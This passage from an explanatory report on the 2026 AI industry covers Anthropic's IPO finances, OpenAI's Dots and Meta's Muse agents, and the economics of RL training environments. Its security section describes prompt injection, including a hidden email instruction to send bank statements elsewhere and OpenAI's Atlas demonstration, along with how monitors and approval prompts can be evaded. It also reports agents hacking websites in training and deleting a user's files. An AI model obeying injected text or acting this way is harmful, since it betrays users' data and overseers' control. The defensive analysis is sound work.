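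The net loss looks far worse. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a loss of $104 billion for the nine months, including a $94 billion accounting charge related to financing agreements. Rijo attributes the equivalent charge for the first half mostly to a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender puts in $1 billion and the shares it could receive become worth $3 billion, the borrower records a $2 billion loss without paying anything. The charge therefore grew as Anthropic's valuation rose.

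Cash flow was stronger. Fortune's Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half, of which Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment. Tully also gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, but that excludes $2.2 billion of pay in shares for a staff of about 5,300, or roughly $415,000 each in six months. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it leaves the other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

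### AI research by AI, competition and liability

Agents are also central to how Anthropic plans to build its next models. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

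Coding agents are useful for AI research because much of it consists of writing and running code. Investment in agents can therefore speed up AI development in general, including the development of better agents. Bengio described how automating ordinary work removes people who would have noticed mistakes, and investment in agents extends this problem to research. An error in a customer's program affects that customer, but an undetected flaw in a training method could carry over into every model developers build with it.

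Mowshowitz criticises the prospectus for mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the alignment of AI with human intentions mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also reads it as ruling out Anthropic slowing development on its own. The brevity is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because companies write these documents for investors. The business plan is stronger evidence, since American law holds companies liable for misleading investors about their plans.

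Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic, own stakes in it and use its models, but they also sell competing AI products. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn about Anthropic's operations from what it buys. Cognition, one level further down the supply chain, has the same weakness in relation to Anthropic.

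Anthropic will depend less on its rivals under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the sites, secure the power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment from them. This arrangement brings large fixed costs. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

Agents also change Anthropic's legal risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, published before the prospectus, the analyst Rolfes argues that the possible damage from a failure grows as agents gain autonomy and access to real systems. Investors could then face legal claims and tighter regulation. Such a failure could drive customers away, so Anthropic might have to pay damages just as its revenue fell. In a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Shareholders can normally lose only what they invested, so victims and governments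 would bear the rest.

New shareholders will have little control over how Anthropic handles these risks. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. These arrangements protect a decision to delay a risky product from a shareholder revolt, but Anthropic would still have to pay its bills during the delay.

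### How much computing Anthropic has committed to buy

Press reports of Anthropic's compute commitments range from $441 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they count different contracts. The lowest figure comes from Tully, who counts seven contracts worth a total of $630 billion and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent of that amount.

*Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, appears to count the same contracts. It divides the $637 billion into about $431 billion of minimum spending and rent, and $206 billion that Anthropic will owe only if it takes the full amount or the supplier delivers. The $441 billion and $637 billion totals are therefore roughly the minimum and maximum cost of one set of contracts.

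Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at "roughly $800b", while Kahn counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that hadn't yet started. Adding these to Kahn's $475 billion gives about $796 billion, which may explain Mowshowitz's figure, provided the two amounts don't overlap.

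Anthropic then signed more contracts. Its prospectus amendment of 2 November listed compute commitments totalling $895.4 billion, and its 10 November amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully | The part of seven contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
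| $542–567 billion | Forlini | Future computing and infrastructure, including capacity starting in 2028–31 |
| $637 billion | The Culled Criterion | The full value of contracts with seven suppliers |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments overall |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing |

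The $900.9 billion is the best overall figure because it is the most recent and comes from Anthropic's own total, but it is incomplete. EconoTimes reports that the earlier total of $895.4 billion excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion, including that amount, by the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months after the first year, or an average of $117 billion a year. Almost all of the remaining $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045, an average of $30 billion a year.

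### Can revenue keep up?

One reason for optimism is that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose, according to Tully, from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 annually also rose, from 950 to 11,900 over roughly a year. The $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter suggests that demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had reserved, which would mean its mistake was ordering too little.

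Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, but it pays only as they deliver the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If a data centre opens a year late, the payments for it also start late.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, as EconoTimes reports. This means it tries to buy only as much computing as it could still afford if growth turned out worse than in about nine out of ten of its forecasts. Anthropic has since agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX and begun to sign leases for Anthropic Direct, so his description may not fit the current commitments. The method also depends on accurate forecasts, and nobody has much experience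 of forecasting a business that grew more than tenfold in a year.

The sceptical case is that Anthropic must pay for much of its capacity for years, but many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that as of June 2026, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service, less than one quarter's revenue. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, which would narrow the gap but also lower its prices.

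Computing costs are also about to rise steeply. They were $5.6 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of about $22 billion. The $70.7 billion due over the next twelve months is more than three times that, and slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. The comparison overstates the effect on profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it, but Anthropic must still pay its suppliers on time.

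Whether Anthropic can cover its computing commitments depends heavily on revenue growth. If revenue grows by 50 per cent a year from the third-quarter annual pace of $68 billion, it will average about $220 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. That is 1.9 times the $117 billion of annual commitments, close to the ratio in Anthropic's one profitable quarter. If revenue grows by 20 per cent a year, the average will be about $114 billion, less than the computing commitments alone. Both rates are far below Anthropic's growth so far, but 20 per cent is fast for a large company.

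The commitments look reasonable if agents keep spreading to new kinds of work, and dangerous if growth levels off after the software industry has adopted them. Anthropic expects its growth rate to fall over time. The long contracts make a slowdown more expensive, since some of the power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. Global Data Center Hub points out that data-centre owners can finance construction because Anthropic has promised to pay them, so a default by Anthropic would also hurt the owners and their lenders.

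The commitments also affect safety, because a developer that owes tens of billions of dollars a year for computing loses a lot of money if it withholds a model for further testing, and has a strong incentive to find more work for its agents. Anthropic writes that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations. Its trust and its founders' votes give it the power to put safety first, but doing so costs more as its fixed bills grow.

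### The share sale

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, above its announced range of $70 to $78, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day and rose on their debut, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). CBS News puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public.

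Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, and existing shareholders sold the rest, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). At $83 each, Anthropic's shares raised about $79 billion before fees. Together with the $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments that Rijo reports for the end of June, this would pay for just over two years of compute commitments if Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs. The sale makes a cash shortage unlikely in the near future, but most of the compute payments fall due later.

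The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Investors paid 53 times revenue for Cognition, a much smaller company, but Anthropic's valuation still depends on a great deal of growth. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated that a valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Growth of 50 per cent a year, enough to make the compute commitments manageable, would bring revenue to about $326 billion. That is below PitchBook's range, and the November offer price was about 55 per cent above the valuation on which that range was based.

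## OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token. OpenAI and Meta also build agents for consumers, who pay a flat monthly fee or nothing. Heavier use by consumers raises the developer's costs but not its revenue, unless the developer can charge someone else, such as the shops where the agent buys things.

### From Operator to Dots

OpenAI released its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025, first to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Operator's model worked from screenshots, so it could use websites designed for people. Operator was slow and made many mistakes, and it handed control back to the user for logins and payments. OpenAI soon sold the same abilities to other companies. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches new tools to help businesses build AI agents* describes software for building agents that search the web, scan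 company files and navigate websites as Operator did.

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, an earlier tool that wrote reports using material from many web pages. It could also run code and read a connected email account. In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a complete web browser that was at first available only for Macs. Atlas had ChatGPT in a side panel and an agent mode that could act on the pages the user had open. Because people used Atlas for their ordinary browsing, its agent could work on sites where they had already logged in.

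Users normally started each job with these products, but Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, can act without a new request. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes assistants that take work through text messages, Slack or Microsoft Teams, remember past conversations and contact the user only when something needs attention. A Dot can keep track of a project or prepare for an appointment using the apps its owner has connected. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), each Dot has its own computer in the cloud.

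OpenAI first offered Dots only on its more expensive plans, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. On 2 December it opened them to $20-a-month Plus subscribers and to those regions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that cost was one reason for the delay. A month earlier, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, had called the agents "compute-heavy" and said a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency.

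OpenAI saved money by sending different tasks to different models instead of using its most powerful model for everything. OpenAI says one newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks such as finding and booking a class. If a task on Astra cost 70 cents and OpenAI could spend $10 of each $20 subscription on running Dots, a subscriber could have about 14 tasks a month on Astra or 100 on Sol. OpenAI needs savings on this scale because, as Forlini reported at the launch, conversations with Dots don't count towards ChatGPT's usage limits.

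### Muse and its 10 million accounts

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, three weeks before OpenAI launched Dots. Muse topped Apple's free app chart, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). People message the agent in its own app or WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can book travel, fill in forms, negotiate a lower bill and keep working after the user closes the app. It can also turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and account for friends' dietary restrictions when planning a dinner party.

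Most people can use Muse for free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, saying the subscriptions help cover computing costs. Muse has no advertising.

CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts after a month and a half. The headline *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes them as users, but someone who sets up a free account may try it once and never return.

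Regular use was much lower. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October that about 25 per cent of the people who had set up Muse, or roughly 2.5 million, used it on any given day. The figure comes from 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the investor call on the financial site Eastmoney. An earlier count in Hutchinson's *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (2026) also shows that fewer people returned to Muse than tried it.

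A quarter of users returning on a typical day is still a good result for a new app. Zuckerberg said Muse was keeping more than twice the share of its users that Threads, Meta's rival to the social network X, kept at the same stage. That comparison favors Muse because many of Threads' first users soon lost interest, although Threads has since overtaken X in monthly users. Six weeks is also too short to show whether people will keep using an agent once the novelty fades.

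### What Meta spends and expects

Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. The company forecasts $135 billion to $145 billion for the full year, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion.

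Only part of this spending is for Muse, because the same data centres also run Meta's advertising and recommendation systems. But Zuckerberg said Meta was building enough capacity over the next few years to serve more than a billion Muse users. He said Muse was very expensive to run for now, but he expected its computing efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year and the product to become highly profitable within several years.

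Meta can afford to wait longer than most companies. It earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the quarter, and Zuckerberg told investors that the existing business would pay for Muse's expansion. Negative free cash flow weakens this argument a little, though Meta held $82.4 billion in cash and securities, roughly equal to its debt.

### Commissions and control of the customer

Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to eventually earn more per user than Meta's existing apps. Those apps bring in several hundred dollars per user each year in the US. Much of Muse's revenue would come from commissions that merchants paid Meta when the agent completed a sale.

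Early use gives this plan some support. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, according to *Meta says shopping is Muse's primary use case* (Hutchinson, 2026). Zuckerberg said more than a quarter of users did something related to shopping and that the average order, including travel, exceeded $200. Purchases in the first week exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to ask the payments company Stripe to raise its credit limits.

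But the commissions are small compared with what Zuckerberg expects. If a quarter of the 10 million account holders each placed one $200 order a month and merchants paid 3 per cent, Meta would receive $180 million a year, about what the whole company now takes in every six hours. That is $18 per account. For commissions alone to bring in $300 per account, the average account holder would have to spend $10,000 a year through Muse. Higher commissions or paid subscriptions would reduce that amount, but Muse would still have to handle a large part of a household's shopping.

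Some businesses also don't want automated customers. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use agents. A restaurant gains little from an agent that books a table and later cancels, or that competes with thousands of other agents for the same table.

Control of the user's accounts may be worth more to Meta and OpenAI than the first commissions. People who switch to another agent would have to reconnect their email, calendar and payment methods and rebuild months of stored preferences. The company that runs the agent can also influence which shop or airline gets the order. Zuckerberg hopes that billions of Muse agents will eventually deal with one another on behalf of people and businesses. Such a network becomes more useful to each member as it grows, so Meta has a reason to offer Muse for free while it is still expensive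 to run.

This also explains OpenAI's rush to launch. OpenAI staff worked long hours before the September launch, a source at the company told Forlini, and OpenAI held back nearly all other major releases for two weeks to announce them together. Voice commands for Dots failed during the live demonstration. TechSpot reports that the launch came less than a day after OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

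However, OpenAI probably didn't create Dots out of fear of Meta. Zuckerberg said Muse took about eight months to develop, so OpenAI is unlikely to have started a comparable product only after seeing it. OpenAI also announced Dots at its annual developer conference, which had a fixed date. Competition with Muse more plausibly affected how much OpenAI tested and polished Dots before that date.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

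Slowing growth in chat subscriptions would give OpenAI another reason to sell agents. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged from two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December. OpenAI responded that it was "rapidly growing". In September many outlets had put the figure at $70 billion, but Axios later reported that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

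These totals combine subscriptions with what businesses pay for tokens, so they can't show whether chat subscriptions have stalled. OpenAI and Anthropic were also cutting prices in the autumn, which can hold revenue flat while use grows. OpenAI's new plans are better evidence that it wants more money from existing subscribers. In September it introduced a $500-a-month plan and reduced the usage included in the $200 plan.

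OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $40 billion, well below the $50 billion annualised figure for the end of September. Both figures can be correct if revenue grew by about 16 per cent a month from the middle of August to the end of September. Growth would then have slowed abruptly to almost nothing in October and November. Part of the gap may instead come from how OpenAI calculates the annualised figure.

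OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. If the adjustment excludes stock compensation, as Anthropic's does, the full loss is larger. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was about a twentieth as large, on higher revenue. The two companies account for partners' sales differently, so their revenues aren't directly comparable, but that can't explain the difference in losses.

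Consumer subscriptions alone are unlikely to close a gap of this size. At $20 a month, OpenAI would need about 182 million additional subscribers to bring in $10.9 billion a quarter, even if serving them cost nothing. Dots make each subscriber more expensive to serve. They could still help if more people keep their subscriptions or move to a higher plan because of them, and OpenAI intends to sell users additional Dots.

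In October and November, OpenAI offered Dots only to people on its more expensive plans, who got one at no extra charge, so the flat revenue in those months doesn't show that Dots have failed. The first useful evidence will be whether Plus subscriptions grow faster after 2 December.

OpenAI's finances may limit how long it has to find out. Forlini cites a report in *The Information* that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors even after lowering both its target and the valuation it sought.

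### Why a useful agent is easy to exploit

An agent that can only search the web is little better than a chatbot, so consumers have no reason to pay for one unless they give it access to their personal accounts and data. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Muse and Dots can access emails, logins and calendar events, and that some agents also read phone notifications. That access also makes mistakes more harmful. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote that an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email.

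Attackers can cause such mistakes through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an email that looks like an invoice could include a line telling the agent to search the inbox for bank statements and send them to another address. This can work because the model receives its owner's request and the contents of an email or web page as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to treat outside material only as information, but nothing in the sequence forces a model to do so.

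The attack only works on an agent that can read hostile text, access something valuable and send information or money out. A shopping agent with access to email can do all three. Removing any one of these abilities would stop the attack, but would also remove much of what the customer is paying for, since the agent must read unfamiliar web pages to compare prices and send information to place an order.

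OpenAI demonstrated prompt injection on Atlas in December 2025. Its researchers planted an email with hidden malicious instructions in a test inbox and asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent found the email, followed the instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI updated Atlas to detect that attack, but wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

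Muse had similar weaknesses. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injection occasionally got past its guardrails in tests before its release. Rare failures harm more people when an agent has millions of users than when it is a laboratory prototype. If 2.5 million people use Muse in a day and an attack succeeds against one in 100,000 of them, it harms 25 people that day.

### The safeguards that Meta and OpenAI describe

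Meta runs each person's Muse on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that other people's agents can't reach. A second agent, Sentinel, checks everything that Muse tries to send to the internet. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Muse asks for approval before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users can limit its access, for example by letting it read their messages but not send any, and can inspect a record of what it has done.

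Muse can use passwords and payment cards without seeing them, because Meta stores them separately. For purchases, Stripe's Link service creates a card number that works only once. These measures make it hard to trick Muse into revealing a password or card number, but they don't stop an attacker from tricking it into misusing an account where it is already logged in. Preventing that depends on Sentinel and the user's approval. Sentinel's separation from Muse helps, but if Sentinel also relies on a language model to judge text, hostile text might mislead both.

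OpenAI built Dots to check with their owner before risky steps, such as permanently erasing data, installing a program or resetting a password. Owners can also write their own rules about what a Dot may do and when it has to ask. These precautions are partly a response to problems during training, when, Forlini reports, OpenAI's agents continued to hack websites and behave in other unintended ways.

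Both companies therefore rely on people to approve the riskiest steps. Meta's executives told Axios that asking about every small action could lead users to approve requests without reading them, so Muse carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. This makes the agent more convenient and the remaining requests more noticeable, but an attacker can try to disguise a harmful action as a routine one. Meta also has a conflict of interest, because it earns a commission only when a sale goes through, and each request for approval gives the customer a chance to abandon the purchase.

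Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that this is a policy Meta could change, not a technical limit. Meta plans to release a confidential version later in 2026 that encrypts the data with a key only the user holds. This would prevent Meta from reading the data, but it wouldn't protect the user from prompt injection, because the agent must still read the user's emails.

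Six weeks after the launch, Zuckerberg told investors that users would also be able to connect Muse to Meta's other services to personalise the content and advertisements they see. In Eastmoney's translation, this is the user's choice, so it doesn't contradict the original promise. But the option gives Meta a financial reason to encourage people to share the information their agents hold, especially if commissions grow more slowly than Zuckerberg expects.

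## Training environments built for agents

Developers train the models behind Claude Code, Dots and similar products in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which gives it broad knowledge but little practice at completing tasks. The developer then gives the model tasks, grades its attempts and adjusts it to make successful behavior more likely. This second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, and for agents it usually takes place in a training environment, a simulated workplace with tasks and automatic grading.

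### Why developers turned to trial and error

OpenAI's models are the clearest example of how much the second stage of training can add. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. About 18 months of improvement therefore came from later training. Anthropic, xAI and Google still gained a lot from pretraining over the same period.

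Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. On the same index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. Anthropic tested the models under differing settings, so the three-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet means little, but the twelve-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is harder to dismiss.

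In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov uses 19 open-weight models to estimate how much of their progress comes from what happens after pretraining. Among models equally good at predicting text, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. This puts the share at about half, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Training environments account for only part of that share, which also includes other gains made after pretraining, such as those from longer written reasoning.

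In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. This is compatible with the evidence above. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces sometimes, so a better pretrained model gives it more useful behaviour to strengthen.

OpenAI probably also relied on reinforcement learning because it was having problems with pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a wider slowdown, with "markedly little progress" in scaling up pretraining, and says AI companies played this down while promoting their models' new reasoning abilities. The gains at Anthropic, xAI and Google suggest that the slowdown wasn't universal, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has since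 fixed its problems. Radar Digital cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, but improvement in capability scores hasn't sped up to match.

### One environment, step by step

Much of what is public about this industry comes from Barber and Denain, who, for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. One environment they describe is a copy of Airbnb in which an agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for particular dates.

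An engineer first builds a working copy of the website, with realistic listings, prices and filters. The real site would be a poor place to practise, because its prices change, mistakes could lead to real bookings, and the owner may block agents. The developer can reset a copy for every attempt and run many copies at once. Kourabi and Patel report that the system behind the Chinese Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments simultaneously.

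Someone then writes a task, which consists of an instruction and a grader. The instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon for three nights in May. The grader for this task is a short program that compares the agent's answer with the right listing, which the task's author knows in advance. For work with no single right answer, such as a slide presentation, the grader can be another language model with a list of criteria.

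The model attempts the task several times. At each step it receives a description of the page and outputs an action, such as clicking or typing, until it gives an answer. Suppose that in some attempts the model sorts the flats by nightly price and overlooks a large cleaning fee, while in others it compares the full cost. The grader gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the model names the right flat and 0 if it doesn't. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the cycle starts again with another task.

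The goal of all this is to maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a task drawn from the training set, y is an attempt by the model with those weights, and R is the grader's score. E means the average over all tasks and possible attempts, weighted by how likely each one is. The software can't compute this average exactly, so it uses samples to estimate it.

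A common method is to compare attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts find the right flat, the group's average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The software makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to those differences.

A single update has a small effect. In a simplified version, the model chooses between comparing full costs, which always works, and sorting by nightly price, which always fails. It starts by choosing the better method 25 per cent of the time. The update raises the log-odds of that method by the learning rate times the average of (reward difference × sensitivity), where the sensitivity is 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. That average is (2 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.1875, so with a learning rate of 1, the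 model would then choose the better method about 28.7 per cent of the time. Over many groups, these small changes add up until the model reliably chooses the better method.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches around 70 per cent. Hard tasks also need more attempts. At a 2 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 15 per cent with eight attempts and 73 per cent with 64.

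### What environments and tasks cost

Barber and Denain collected most of the following prices, and Kourabi and Patel reported the price of a simple website copy.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 |
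| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, according to two founders.

The copy of the application is often the smallest expense, because one copy can support hundreds of tasks. A $20,000 copy of a website with 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $320,000, and the computing to train on those tasks would cost another $720,000. A developer that buys poor tasks to save money therefore risks wasting more on computing.

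Coding tasks can be much cheaper because programmers have already done most of the work. When they fix a bug in a shared project, they often add a test that fails without the fix and passes with it. That test can then grade an agent's work. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes, a yield of just under 5 per cent. This supply of cheap, gradable tasks helps explain why coding agents became a commercial success first. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are buying failed startups for their private code, which can supply tasks that no rival has.

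Office work, including expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records, is now a major growth area. Environments for these tasks require new copies of business software and people who know the job. Bankers, doctors and lawyers, usually working as contractors, write the tasks, model solutions and grading criteria.

### Suppliers and buyers

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 startups that sell environments. In January 2026 most had fewer than 20 staff and between one and three customers. Older companies that used to supply human-labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, also sell environments. Their main advantage is that they can quickly find people to write tasks. In *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, Lazarus (2026) compares the products of one startup, Deeptune, to a flight simulator for agents learning to use Excel, Salesforce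 and Slack. Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026 so that it could supply both tasks and the applications in which agents carry them out.

Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers and is often a new supplier's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think it wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on training data overall, and has bought copies of hundreds of websites for ChatGPT agent. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it has less need to pay for imitations of them.

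Developers also build environments themselves, partly because ordering them reveals to the supplier what the next model will be trained to do. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers, several of Meta's rivals largely stopped using Scale. In March 2026 hackers stole data from Mercor, including records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta organises its reinforcement learning. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Lazarus in July that every leading developer had since expanded its business with the company. This appears to conflict with a report two weeks later that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and not resumed it.

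### Is Anthropic spending $1 billion?

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 article in *The Information* reporting that Anthropic had talked about spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), published in January, the venture capital firm Wing VC estimated that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year and would likely spend three to five times as much into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $99 million would bring spending to less than $500 million.

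Anthropic had only discussed spending the $1 billion, whereas Wing VC estimated actual spending on outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. The estimate therefore leaves out Anthropic's own staff and probably some of the experts it hires through other firms. Wing VC has invested in an environment maker, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026), so it has more reason to exaggerate demand than to understate it. This makes its low estimate fairly credible for the time.

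Suppliers' sales have grown a great deal since then. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of another report in *The Information*, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, of which $559 million, or about 91 per cent, came from AI model developers. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company's run-rate revenue reached $2 billion in June. These figures cover all of Mercor's training data and evaluation work, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

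Smaller suppliers give a better idea of spending on environments alone. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work, has mid-eight-figure run-rate revenue, or around $50 million. Its customers include four of the five largest American developers of closed models. Shao also reports that nearly half of Scale AI's new data projects involved environments by February.

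If environments made up a similar share of what developers paid Mercor, they would have brought it around $280 million in six months. This is a rough guess, because environments' share of projects may differ from their share of revenue. Still, with dozens of other suppliers, it makes total industry spending of over $1 billion a year plausible. It is uncertain whether Anthropic alone spends that much, but it could afford to. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, so $1 billion would add about 2.5 per cent.

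Suppliers are investing as though demand will continue. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data to build environments from. This is a supplier's plan, so it shouldn't be added to what developers spend.

### Reward hacking

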